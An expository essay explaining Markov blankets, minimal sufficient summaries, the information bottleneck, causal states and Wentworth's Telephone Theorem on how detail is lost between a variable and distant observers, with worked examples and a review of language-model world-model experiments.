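# Markov blankets and abstraction: what outside observers, and goals, can depend on when only a summary of a variable is visible

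## Markov blankets and the claim about distant observers

A transistor in a computer's processor has an exact voltage, which wavers slightly from moment to moment, and a state, on or off. A few microns away, only the state matters. If someone types 4+3, the 7 that appears on the screen depends on which transistors were on, and two slightly different voltages that both count as "on" produce the same 7. Similarly, a star's pull on a distant star depends on its total mass and position, and the churning of its plasma makes no practical difference.

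John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, used both examples in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) and *Public Static What is Abstraction* (2020). He argued that every variable interacts with distant things only through the variables around it, and that most of the detail does not get past them. He concluded that an agent whose goals concern only distant things has reason to care about the on/off state but not the voltage. The argument combines the Markov blanket, an old idea from probability theory, with a much less settled claim about how little information a blanket lets through.

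### Independence and information

A random variable is a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall in Leeds, with a probability attached to each value it may take. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values of several variables. Schlüter (2011) points out in *A survey on independence-based Markov networks learning* that a table of the joint distribution of n two-valued variables needs 2ⁿ rows. For thirty variables, that is about a billion rows. If all thirty were independent, thirty tables of two rows each would be enough. Full independence is rare, but a weaker form of independence is common.

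That property is conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if someone who already knows Z learns nothing new about X from Y. Two thermometers in one room tend to agree, yet to someone who knows the room's true temperature the first reading is no help in predicting the second. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, write the condition as

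P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for all values x, y and z where z has a probability above zero. The vertical bar reads "given". An equivalent form is P(y | x, z) = P(y | z): with z in hand, x drops out of the prediction of y.

Independence either holds or fails, whereas mutual information comes in degrees. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that someone learns on average about X from the value of Y:

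I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The result of a fair coin toss and a clear photograph of it share one bit of information, while the results of two independent tosses share none. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the number of bits that Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. It is never negative, and *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) notes that it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. When a claim of conditional independence is slightly wrong, we can therefore measure the error in bits.

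A directed graph shows variables as nodes and direct influence as arrows, such as an arrow from rain to wet pavement. Each arrow runs from a parent to its child. A Bayesian network is a directed graph with no directed cycles, together with a joint distribution in which each variable, given its parents, is independent of all other variables that do not descend from it. The joint distribution is then a product of one factor per variable, P(variable | its parents), so the modeller doesn't need a single table of every combination of values, which can have a billion rows.

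### Blanket and boundary

Judea Pearl coined the terms Markov blanket and Markov boundary in 1988. A Markov blanket of X is a set M of other variables such that X is conditionally independent, given M, of every variable outside M. Anyone who knows the values of all the variables in M learns nothing more about X by measuring others. The set of all other variables is always a blanket, and adding a variable to a blanket gives another blanket. A Markov boundary is a blanket from which no variable can be removed without losing the independence. Usage varies, though. Schlüter and, more recently, *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reserve the name "Markov blanket" for the minimal set.

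In a directed graph, the boundary of X normally consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The last group is the least obvious, and the example of a garden path shows why it is included.

```
            season
           ↙      ↘
    sprinkler      rain
           ↘      ↙
         wet pavement
              ↓
      slippery pavement
```

The sprinkler has one parent, the season, and one child, the wet pavement. Suppose that in the present season the sprinkler runs on half of all days, rain falls on half of all days regardless of the sprinkler, and either is enough to wet the pavement. Someone who knows the season and sees wet pavement can rule out only the case of no sprinkler and no rain. The sprinkler is on in two of the three equally likely cases that remain, so the probability that it is on is 2/3. Learning that it rained lowers this probability to 1/2,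 because the rain accounts for the water, while learning that it did not rain raises it to 1. Since rain still affects the probability when the season and the pavement are known, those two variables alone are not a Markov blanket for the sprinkler, but they form one together with rain. Slipperiness adds no further information, because it depends on the sprinkler only through the wet pavement. Pearl and colleagues use a graph of the same shape, with numbers in place of names, and give the corresponding three nodes as the blanket.

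The general rule behind the example is d-separation, a test that uses a graph's arrows to identify independences. Influence between two variables travels along paths, in either direction. Knowing a variable on a path blocks the path, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. In that case the path is already blocked, and knowing the variable or any of its descendants opens it. A blanket that contains a child of X therefore opens a path from X to the child's other parents, and must also contain those parents to block it. Pearl and colleagues report that every independence the test finds holds in the distribution, and that the test finds every independence that follows from those used to build the graph.

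Pearl and colleagues warn that the blanket read off a graph's arrows need not be minimal, and that a graph built with the variables in another order may show X with fewer neighbours. If the graph is "faithful", meaning that the distribution contains no independences beyond those visible in the graph, the parents, children and co-parents form the only boundary. Otherwise, there can be more than one. For example, if one sensor measures a temperature and feeds two displays that always agree, either display makes the other redundant, so each is a boundary of the temperature within this small system. Liu and Liu call such variables information equivalent and prove that there can be more than one boundary only where they occur.

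A real transistor consists of a great many variables, and the definitions also apply to sets of variables. *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2019) describes the blanket of a set as the layer just outside it, through which the set depends on everything else. The paper also defines a blanket "in the direction of" a chosen target. Of the minimal sets that separate the original set from the target, this is the one nearest to the original set. For a transistor and a screen, it leaves out neighbouring components that are irrelevant to the screen, so it suits the case of a single distant observer better than the full blanket does.

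### The blanket as a cut

Wentworth prefers an equivalent picture in which the co-parents need no special mention. Each arrow is a channel that carries one message, the parent's value, to the child. If a line divides the graph into two parts, the arrows that cross it carry every message between the parts, and the two parts are independent given the values on those arrows.

To prove this, let A and B be the two sides, and let M contain every variable with an arrow to the opposite side. The joint distribution is a product of factors, one for each variable given its parents. The factor for a variable in A involves only variables in A and M, because any parent in B has an arrow into A and so belongs to M. The same holds for B. Once the values of M are fixed, the product splits into a part that depends only on the rest of A and a part that depends only on the rest of B, so the rest of A and the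 rest of B are conditionally independent given M.

In the garden path example, a line around the sprinkler and the wet pavement crosses three arrows: from season to sprinkler, from rain to wet pavement, and from wet pavement to slipperiness. These arrows carry the values of season, rain and wetness, the same three variables as before. The co-parent is included because the line encloses X's children as well as X.

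Wentworth illustrates a Markov blanket with a box that someone shuts at noon and opens at one. During that hour, the contents and the rest of the world can affect each other only through the walls. The contents at noon connect the inside to everything earlier, and the contents at one connect it to everything later. The blanket therefore consists of the contents at those two moments and the state of the walls throughout the hour.

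Wentworth argues that the idea has substance because it claims that the list of channels between the two sides is complete. Without that point, it can sound like a tautology, as if the two sides were independent except where they are not. An engineer who says that three wires form a blanket between two circuits is denying that there is any other channel, such as the power supply or a stray magnetic field, and an experiment can prove the engineer wrong.

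### The two claims

Let X be the detailed state of some part of the world, Z the variables near it, and Y any other variable. Wentworth's 2020 argument amounts to two propositions.

1. Distant variables depend on X only through a summary f(X): for every such Y, P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).
2. An agent whose goals do not explicitly involve X or the things near it cares only about controlling f(X), and is indifferent between two states of X that have the same f(X).

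For the transistor, f gives the value "on" to 0.93 volts and to 0.97 volts alike. What counts as near is open to choice: *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* allows closeness in space or time, or membership of a Markov blanket in a graph. The blanket is the choice that connects the first proposition to established theory, because if Z is a blanket of X, then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | z) · P(z | X)

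where the sum runs over all values z of the blanket. The formula also clears up a possible confusion about who knows what. To an observer who knows Z exactly, X is irrelevant, and so is any summary of it. The first proposition concerns observers who do not know Z and must average over it, as a person at a screen averages over the voltages of wires that nobody has measured.

The second proposition is about what an agent has reason to want, rather than what it can predict. Wentworth connected it with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. He reasoned that if f(X) is all of X that matters far away, agents with all sorts of distant goals will compete to control f(X). This doesn't follow from the first proposition alone, because an agent that controls X sets its value, whereas the first proposition describes someone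 who finds X already at that value.

X appears in the formula only in the factor P(z | X), which describes how the surroundings respond to X. The weak point is that the definition of a Markov blanket does not restrict this factor. The definition specifies which variables X affects the outside through, but not how much information about X passes through them.

Suppose X takes eight values with equal probability, so it carries three bits, and a single neighbouring wire Z is its blanket. If the voltage of Z matches X value for value, Z holds all three bits, and an instrument Y further along can recover X completely. If Z registers only whether X lies in the upper or lower half of its range, it holds one bit. If Z does not respond to X at all, it holds none. Z is a Markov blanket in all three cases. By the chain rule that Liu and Liu use in their proofs, Y and Z together provide I(X; Z) + I(X;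 Y | Z) bits about X. The second term is zero because Z is a blanket, so Y alone can never provide more than I(X; Z), the mutual information between X and Z. A blanket therefore limits what an outside observer can learn about X, but the limit can be as high as all the information in X.

For the same reason, the first proposition is trivially true if f(X) is allowed to be X, and it has content only where f discards information. In computer programs, the designer decides what is discarded. *Public Static What is Abstraction* treats these as cases with a hard boundary and no intermediate variables, where the rest of the program receives a function's output but has no access to its inner steps. For transistors and stars, Wentworth relies on noise in the intermediate variables, and he presents the result as an empirical fact about our universe. He imagines a different universe that works like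 a cryptographic hash function, in which changing any one bit of the input alters the whole output, so almost any prediction would require almost perfect knowledge of everything. Every object in such a universe could have a Markov blanket, and f(X) would still have to contain nearly all of X.

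## What the summary f(X) must keep

Wentworth's first proposition is trivial unless f(X) discards some of the detail in X. For any given outside variable Y, one way of grouping the states of X discards as much detail as possible without making any forecast of Y worse.

### The smallest sufficient summary

A summary f(X) is sufficient for Y if

P(Y = y | f(X) = f(x)) = P(Y = y | X = x)

for every value y and every state x that has a probability above zero. The usual shorthand is P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X). Someone who knows only f(X) then makes the same forecast of Y as someone who knows X in full. In bits, the condition is I(f(X); Y) = I(X; Y). The left side can never exceed the right, because no computation on X can add information about Y. Information theorists call this rule the data processing inequality, and a sufficient summary is one that reaches the limit.

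Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the choice of Y. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses speech as an example. A transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave, yet it keeps all the words. It is a poor summary for someone who wants to know who was speaking.

The smallest sufficient summary assigns to each state x the distribution g(x) = P(Y | X = x), which lists the probability of every value of Y. Two states have the same value of g exactly when they lead to the same forecast of Y. So g sorts the states of X into classes by their forecasts, and any distinct labels for those classes would work as well as the distributions.

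To see that g is sufficient, suppose someone learns only that g(X) = q. Every state that is still possible gives the forecast q, so any weighted average of these forecasts is also q. Wentworth gives the example of a person who calculates a probability from a large data set, then loses the data when the computer dies overnight. The person remembers the answer, and it is still the right probability to assign.

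It is also minimal. Let h be any other sufficient summary. By the definition of sufficiency, the forecast that follows from h(x) is P(Y | X = x), which is g(x). Anyone who knows h(x) can therefore work out g(x). Put in terms of classes, h may divide the classes of g more finely, but it may never merge two of them. Nothing in the argument depends on what X and Y are, so a minimal summary always exists. (For continuous variables, the classes are unique only up to sets of states with zero probability.)

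Suppose X is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, so it carries 2 bits, and Y is either 0 or 1. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.1 in states 1 and 2, and 0.9 in states 3 and 4. There are two classes, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the minimal summary carries 1 bit. If X is unknown, the two values of Y are equally likely, so Y has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing X reduces this to 0.469 bits, so X and Y share 0.531 bits. Knowing only the class of X reduces the uncertainty by the same amount.

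### Sufficient statistics and causal states

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea of sufficiency around 1920 for inferring an unknown parameter from data. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias, and the order of heads and tails adds no information about it. The data correspond to X and the bias to Y. Here Y influences X, but the definition applies whichever way the influence runs.

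The forecast P(bias | tosses) depends on the prior, which is how plausible each bias was before the first toss. A person who starts with a different prior will compute a different g(x) from the same ten tosses. But the classes stay the same, as long as the prior does not rule out any bias. Two sequences of tosses lead to the same conclusion about the bias exactly when the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every possible bias, and this ratio does not depend on the prior.

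Computational mechanics, a research programme that James Crutchfield and colleagues began in 1989, applies the same construction to processes that unfold in time, with the past as X and the future as Y. Two pasts belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) also consider the case of a single input and output, where the causal states are exactly the classes of g. They note that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had arrived at essentially the same classes in his work on scientific explanation, apparently without anyone noticing the link to sufficient statistics.

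*Computational Mechanics* (2001), by the same two authors, proves that causal states are sufficient, minimal and, apart from pasts of zero probability, unique. Any coarser grouping would put pasts with different forecasts in the same class. Someone who knows only the class must average those forecasts, and the averaged forecast is less certain than the separate forecasts are on average. *What Is a Macrostate?* uses the result to define the large-scale states of physical systems, and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies causal states to one-dimensional chains of spins.

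Two further results from this work also apply to Wentworth's argument. The first is that a summary can need more bits than Y reveals about X. *Computational Mechanics* proves that the causal state contains at least as much information as the past and future share, and it often contains more. In the four-state example, the summary holds 1 bit, although Y carries only 0.531 bits about X. A forecaster has to know whether the chance is 10% or 90%, but a single value of Y doesn't reliably show which it was.

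The other is that the classes become finer as Y includes more. Consider a process that repeats 0, 0, 1 forever. The next symbol is 0 both after a 1 and after the first 0 in a cycle, so these two pasts belong to the same class if Y is only the next symbol. They belong to different classes if Y is the next two symbols, because the first past leads to 0, 0 and the second to 0, 1. A summary that keeps everything needed to predict one step ahead may therefore lose information needed to predict two.

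### Near-ties

Exact sufficiency is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If the probability for state 2 in the four-state example were 0.11 instead of 0.1, states 1 and 2 would no longer give the same forecast, so the minimal summary would have three classes and carry 1.5 bits.

| Summary | Bits in the summary | Bits it gives about Y |
|---|---|---|
| All states together | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 | 0.5232 |
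| {1}, {2} and {3, 4} | 1.5 | 0.5233 |
| X itself | 2 | 0.5233 |

The definition requires the summary to keep an extra half bit that adds about 0.0001 bits of information about Y, even though few people would choose to keep it.

Almost any real case resembles this one. A transistor at 0.93 volts and the same transistor at 0.97 volts may give chances of an error on the screen that differ only in the fifteenth decimal place, but exact classes would still separate the two voltages. Most distributions have no sufficient summary much smaller than the data. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, says that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics. Taken literally, this conflicts with the construction of g, which always works for variables with finitely many values.

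The first proposition is therefore more plausible as a claim about approximate summaries. The natural measure of the error is I(X; Y | f(X)), the number of bits X adds about Y for someone who already knows f(X). It is zero when the summary is sufficient, and 0.0001 bits for the two-class summary in the table. With this measure, "the exact voltage doesn't matter far away" means that I(X; Y | f(X)) is small, though not necessarily zero.

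### Replacing a variable in a causal graph

So far, we have considered only X and Y. In a causal graph, X has parents and children, and replacing X with f(X) affects them too. Wentworth describes a procedure for making the replacement.

1. Choose the variable X, and decide which other variables count as nearby.
2. Average over the nearby variables, to find how the probabilities of everything beyond them depend on X.
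3. Replace X by a summary f(X) that is sufficient for everything beyond the nearby variables.
4. For each value of f(X), choose one representative state of X, and let all the children of X respond as if X were in that state.

The second step settles what a summary should keep when one variable's relevance depends on another. Suppose a program returns the value of A if a switch is on and the value of B if it is off. The details of B matter only when the switch is off, so whether a summary should keep them seems to depend on the switch. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* averages over whatever is nearby, so if the switch is nearby, the summary keeps what matters about B as long as the switch has some chance of being off. Similarly, someone planning the Los Angeles end of a drive from San Francisco can average over the streets at the San Francisco end, and needs only the choice of highway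 and the rough time of arrival.

The third step has to treat all the distant variables jointly, because after averaging over nearby variables, a summary that is sufficient for each distant variable separately may not be sufficient for the whole set. Encryption is an example. Let X be a one-bit message and let a nearby coin toss serve as the key. The coded message Y equals X if the coin shows heads and the opposite of X if it shows tails. Averaged over the coin, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the message was, so a summary that discards X entirely is sufficient for Y. But if a copy of the key exists far away, the copy and Y together reveal the message, so that summary is not sufficient for the pair.

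The fourth step is needed because f(X) may not determine which value of X its children should use. Suppose X can be −1, 0 or 1, and f(X) = X². When f(X) = 1, X could be −1 or 1, and a child of X may behave differently in the two cases. Wentworth's answer is that either value will do, provided that all the children use the same one. For example, let A and B be two children that each copy X, and let the distant variable Y be their product. In the original model Y equals X², so it is 0 or 1. If A uses 1 while B uses −1, then Y is −1, which is impossible in the original model. If both use 1 or both use −1, Y is correctly 1. In a digital circuit, the supply voltage can represent every voltage that counts as "on", and the ground voltage every voltage that counts as "off".

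The simplified graph gives correct answers about distant variables but can give wrong ones about nearby variables. An engineer can use it to predict a wire's voltage from its voltage a few seconds earlier, but not to find how the exact voltages in two adjacent wires vary together at the same moment, because the third step didn't require f(X) to preserve that relationship.

### The medical sensor

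Wentworth's most detailed example is a medical sensor. It measures a quantity T, such as a patient's temperature, that stays constant for a short time. The sensor takes several readings M₁, M₂ and so on, each with independent error, and averages them. Starting and stopping the device adds a little more error, and the display shows the result Y.

```
        true value T
        ↙    ↓    ↘
      M₁    M₂    M₃
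        ↘    ↓    ↙
         display Y
```

Here the inner variable is the list of readings. The device computes the display from their average, so the average is sufficient for Y. Replacing the list with the average gives a much simpler chain, from the true value to the average to the display, which predicts the display exactly as well as the full model.

The chain contains no individual readings, so nobody can use it to tell whether the first reading was unusually high, or what that reading alone implies about the patient. Nor can anyone use it to predict the effect of an intervention that changes one reading and leaves the rest alone. Less obviously, the average may lose some of the readings' information about the true value, T, even though it keeps everything in them that affects the display.

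Whether the average of the readings keeps all their information about the true temperature T depends on the errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average is sufficient for T. Suppose instead that each error is equally likely to be anything up to half a degree in either direction, and that the readings are 36.5, 36.7 and 37.4 degrees. The true temperature must lie within half a degree of every reading, so it is between 36.9 and 37.0. The average is 36.87, which is outside this range. For errors of this kind, the lowest and highest readings contain all the information about T, and someone who has only the average cannot recover them.

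Wentworth's remedy is to keep the average, which is relevant to the display, and any information the readings give about T. His general rule is that a summary should keep the information relevant to the variable's Markov blanket, which for the list of readings consists of T and Y. Such a summary also keeps the information relevant to every other variable, such as the dose a nurse chooses after looking at the display. The readings are relevant to the dose only through the probabilities they give to T and Y, and a summary that is sufficient for T and Y jointly leaves those probabilities unchanged.

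If Z is a Markov blanket of X, the function that maps x to P(Z | X = x) is a sufficient summary of X for everything outside the blanket. A distant observer may need less, because this summary keeps all the information X carries about Z. How much less depends on the repeated noise between the blanket and the observer.

The larger summary also lets Wentworth put the individual readings back into the model. Given the summary, the readings are independent of both T and Y, so they can form a child of the summary that affects nothing else. The model then gives correct answers to probabilistic questions about single readings again, but still not to questions about altering a single reading.

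### Learning a summary from data

In these examples, someone already knew which states give similar forecasts. Tishby and his co-authors proposed a way to find a summary from the joint distribution of X and Y. Let S be a summary of X that may involve some chance, so that the same state can receive different labels on different occasions. Their "information bottleneck" chooses S to minimise

I(S; X) − β · I(S; Y)

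The first term is the number of bits that S keeps about X, and the second is the number of useful bits among them, multiplied by a positive number β. When β is small, compression matters most, and at β = 0 the best choice is to give every state the same label. As β grows, information about Y matters more.

Merging states 1 and 2, whose values of 0.1 and 0.11 are nearly equal, shortens the summary by half a bit and loses about 0.0001 bits of information about Y, so it is worthwhile as long as β is below roughly 5,000. Merging all four states shortens the summary by another bit but loses 0.523 bits about Y, which is worthwhile only if β is below about 1.9. Between these two values of β, the two-class summary beats both the one-class and the three-class summary.

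Tishby and colleagues show that the best S satisfies

P(s | x) ∝ P(s) · exp(−β · D(x, s))

where D(x, s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y | x) and P(Y | s). This quantity measures how much worse someone does by using the label's forecast instead of the state's own forecast, and it is zero only when the two agree. Each state therefore tends to receive a label whose forecast is close to its own, which is a softer version of the rule that defines the classes of g. Earlier theories of compression required the user to say in advance which distortions matter. Here the measure of distortion follows from the choice of Y.

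The formula is circular because a label's forecast depends on which states receive that label. The algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between assigning states to labels and recalculating the labels' forecasts until they stop changing.

According to Tishby and colleagues, a very large β pushes the summary towards arbitrarily fine detail. Shalizi and Crutchfield add that the detail stops at the causal states, which are the best summary in the limit. In the original four-state example, no value of β justifies separating state 1 from state 2, because doing so lengthens the summary without adding information about Y. Shalizi and Crutchfield also object that the choice of β is arbitrary, though it determines how much prediction the method gives up: 1/β bits for each bit saved in the summary. They find this acceptable for practical data compression but prefer the exact causal states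 for describing the structure of a natural process.

### Summaries written in words

The original bottleneck method needs the joint distribution of X and Y, which is impractical to estimate when X is a long text. In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to summarize such texts. A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Theirs predicted text-based games, in which a player reads a description of a room, types a command and reads what happens next. Here X is the history of the game so far, f(X) is a written list of facts, and Y is the next description. The list is sufficient if, for any action, it predicts the next description as well as the full history does.

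They compared three designs:

- A stateless model reads the whole history and predicts the next description directly.
- A leaky model writes a list of facts, then predicts from both the list and the history.
- A strict model writes a list of facts and loses access to the history. It uses the list and the player's action to write an updated list, and predicts the next description from the updated list and the action.

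Good predictions from a leaky model provide no information about its list, because the model could write the same meaningless word every time and predict from the history alone. Gao and colleagues prove that such a model can still be optimal. In the strict design, the model can predict only from the list, so accurate prediction is evidence that the list is sufficient.

Gao and colleagues make this precise in their first theorem, which is that a strict model's list is sufficient if its predictions are optimal. As stated, the theorem is too strong, because it allows the model to write its list at random. If a history implies a 70% chance that the next room is dark, the model could write "dark" 70% of the time and "light" otherwise, then predict whatever it wrote. Averaged over its random choices, the prediction is perfect, but a reader who sees only the word "dark" knows less than one who has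 the history. The theorem holds if each history always produces the same list, as it did when they tested their models. They also prove a more useful result that allows for randomness and imperfect predictions. The information about the next description that the list omits is at most the average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the predictions made from the lists actually written.

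A strict model is difficult to train because a list of words, unlike a list of numbers, can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. For each history, the model wrote several candidate lists, several updates of each list and several predictions from each update. Predictions earned rewards for matching the real next description, and each list received the average reward of the predictions that followed from it. Lists also earned a reward if removing a fact made the predictions worse. This discourages superfluous facts and so pushes a sufficient summary towards a minimal one.

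They tested the designs on 2,726 plays of TextWorld, a set of household games, and 600 of ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks. The simulators record the true state of each game, so the researchers could check the lists against the facts needed to produce the next description. They scored predictions and lists by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and false facts. The table gives results for the most complex descriptions, which need at least four facts in TextWorld and thirty in ScienceWorld. The models have 4 billion or 32 billion parameters.

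| Game and model size | Prediction: stateless | Prediction: leaky | Prediction: strict | List: leaky | List: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 4 billion | 0.634 | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| TextWorld, 32 billion | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 0.562 | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
| ScienceWorld, 32 billion | 0.565 | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |

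The TextWorld results fit the theory best. The leaky and strict models predicted about equally well, but the strict models wrote lists that scored 21% and 25% higher.

The ScienceWorld results are harder to interpret. The strict models predicted much better than the stateless ones, even though the stateless models could see the entire history. By the data processing inequality, a list written from the history can't contain more information about the next description than the history does, so the advantage must come from how well the models used the information, or from their training. The stateless models learned by imitating examples, the leaky ones by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the strict ones by the new method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cutting off the history.

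Even the best lists, with a score of 0.624, had many needed facts missing or wrong. But the score may understate how useful a list is, because a model can predict well from facts that differ from the simulator's own.

Gao and colleagues define sufficiency only in terms of the next description. As with the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, a list can pass this test and still fail further ahead. For example, a key in a closed drawer may have no effect on the next description but decide the game ten moves later. The researchers therefore also had the models predict several steps ahead without seeing any new descriptions. In TextWorld, with the 4-billion-parameter models, the strict list scored 0.305 after one step and the leaky list scored 0.290. After nine steps, the strict list scored 0.210, about twice the leaky list's 0.106. The leaky model had learned to rely on a true history, but over several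 steps it had only its own earlier predictions to use.

In the strict design, the model writes its list from the history in a single pass, and if it leaves out the key, no later step can recover it. Any summary that replaces its original has this drawback.

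## How details are lost between the variable and a distant observer

The layers of matter around a physical variable are restricted in the same way as the strict model's list of facts. Heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the kitchen through the air next to the toaster, then through the air around that, and so on. If the nearest layer of air carries no information about some detail of the toaster, no layer further out can either. How much information about X reaches a distant observer therefore depends on how much each layer loses.

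### Information along a chain of layers

Draw a series of Markov blankets around X, each enclosing the one before, and call these layers L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. Since Lₙ is a blanket, Lₙ₊₁ can depend on X only through Lₙ:

```
X → L₁ → L₂ → L₃ → …
```

The layers may be shells in space, such as the shells of air around the toaster, or moments in time, such as successive snapshots of the contents of a sealed box.

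The data processing inequality applies to every chain of this kind. Information about X can stay equal or fall from one layer to the next, but it can never rise:

I(X; Lₙ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Lₙ)

A summary computed from X is the special case with no noise. To prove the general rule, count in two ways the bits that two neighbouring layers together provide about X. Starting with Lₙ, the total is I(X; Lₙ), because Lₙ₊₁ adds nothing once Lₙ is known. Starting with Lₙ₊₁, the total is I(X; Lₙ₊₁) + I(X; Lₙ | Lₙ₊₁). The two totals must agree, so

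I(X; Lₙ) − I(X; Lₙ₊₁) = I(X; Lₙ | Lₙ₊₁)

The right side can't be negative, which proves the inequality. It also gives the exact size of the loss.

### A coarse bit and a fine bit

Suppose X consists of two independent bits, one coarse and one fine, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The coarse bit could represent whether a transistor is on or off, and the fine bit whether its voltage is in the upper or lower half of the range for that state. Each layer copies the coarse bit perfectly but flips the fine bit with probability 0.2.

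After one layer, the copy of the fine bit matches the original with probability 0.8. After two layers, it matches if neither layer flipped it or both did, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The correlation here is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch, which is 0.6 after one layer. Each further layer multiplies the correlation by 0.6, so after n layers it is 0.6ⁿ.

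| Layers | Correlation of the fine bit | Chance of guessing the fine bit | Bits left about the fine bit | Bits left about the coarse bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.278 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 68% | 0.096 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 53.9% | 0.004 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 50.3% | 0.00003 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 50.002% | 0.000000001 | 1 |

Once the correlation is small, the remaining information is roughly proportional to its square, so each layer passes on about 36% of what it receives. An observer ten layers away would need about 27,000 independent transmissions of the same fine bit to guess it correctly 84% of the time.

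At every finite distance, however, the exact minimal summary is all of X, because the two values of the fine bit lead to slightly different forecasts even for layer 20. Wentworth's first proposition is therefore false as an exact equation at every layer if f(X) is the coarse bit alone. It works very well as an approximation, because the error, I(X; Lₙ | f(X)), eventually falls below any tolerance an observer might choose. The column of bits left about the fine bit lists this error.

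The number of layers needed to lose the detail depends on the noise. If each layer flipped the fine bit with probability 0.001, an observer ten layers away would still have 0.92 bits of information about it, and an observer a thousand layers away would have about 0.01. Starlight still forms a sharp point in the eye after crossing many light years. Wentworth treats such cases as chains of many layers that each pass on the pattern almost perfectly. Distance matters in his argument only because more distance usually means more noise.

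Predictable changes don't lose information. If every layer always flipped the fine bit, an observer who knew the number of layers could work out the original. Similarly, air a metre from the toaster is cooler than air beside it, but a person who knows by how much can correct for the difference. The uncertainty about the toaster's temperature comes from unpredictable draughts.

### The Telephone Theorem

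In 2021, Wentworth argued for a general result about such chains, that over many layers, information disappears unless nearly every layer passes it on nearly perfectly. Wentworth named the result after the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. A player may be unsure whether a word was "dish" or "fish" and still have a good idea of the message. By the end of the line, the words are usually lost, but the rough length of the message may survive.

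The theorem concerns an endless chain in which L₁ carries a finite amount of information about X. For each layer there is a function fₙ with two properties:

- fₙ(Lₙ) contains everything that Lₙ reveals about X.
- As n grows, the difference between fₙ(Lₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Lₙ₊₁) tends to zero.

Wentworth calls an equality between fₙ(Lₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Lₙ₊₁) a deterministic constraint. In the two-bit chain, the constraint is that the coarse bit in one layer always equals the coarse bit in the next.

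The proof begins with the data processing inequality, which implies that the information about X never rises from one layer to the next. That information also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and the loss between successive layers must shrink towards zero.

Suppose first that the loss between two layers is exactly zero. Then the inner layer tells nothing more about X to someone who knows the outer one. The outer layer never tells anything more to someone who knows the inner one. So for every pair of values lₙ and lₙ₊₁ that can occur together,

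P(X | lₙ) = P(X | lₙ, lₙ₊₁) = P(X | lₙ₊₁)

Let fₙ(lₙ) be the distribution P(X | Lₙ = lₙ), which is what someone who sees the layer should conclude about X. The equation above means that fₙ(Lₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Lₙ₊₁) with probability 1. fₙ is the minimal summary g from the previous section, with Lₙ in place of X and X in place of Y, so it keeps everything the layer reveals about X.

Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* works through this case for variables with finitely many values and also proves the converse, that two layers carry equal amounts of information about X if they share a quantity containing everything each of them reveals about X. A step in the chain therefore loses no information about X exactly when the two layers share such a quantity.

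In most chains, the loss from one layer to the next keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023) proves formally that the distributions of X given each layer still converge to a limit. For any two layers Lₘ and Lₙ, with m < n, the loss between them equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(X | Lₘ) and P(X | Lₙ). Since the total remaining loss shrinks towards zero, these distributions must be close to one another for all sufficiently distant layers, so they converge.

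In plain terms, the theorem is modest. An observer who wants to know about X needs only the conclusion that a layer supports, and that conclusion can't keep changing substantially forever. Wentworth valued the theorem mainly as a way to make calculations practical. Calculating directly how one part of a chair depends on a distant part means averaging over every combination of states of the wood in between, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Finding quantities that stay equal from layer to layer means solving equations, which is often hard but usually more manageable.

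### A box of gas and pieces of string

Wentworth's physical example is a sealed box of gas. Each layer is a snapshot of the positions and velocities of all the molecules at one moment. The molecules keep colliding, and a tiny change in one path soon makes a large difference to many others. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Wentworth concludes that an early snapshot provides no information about a much later one beyond these quantities, which would explain why physicists can describe a gas by a few such quantities.

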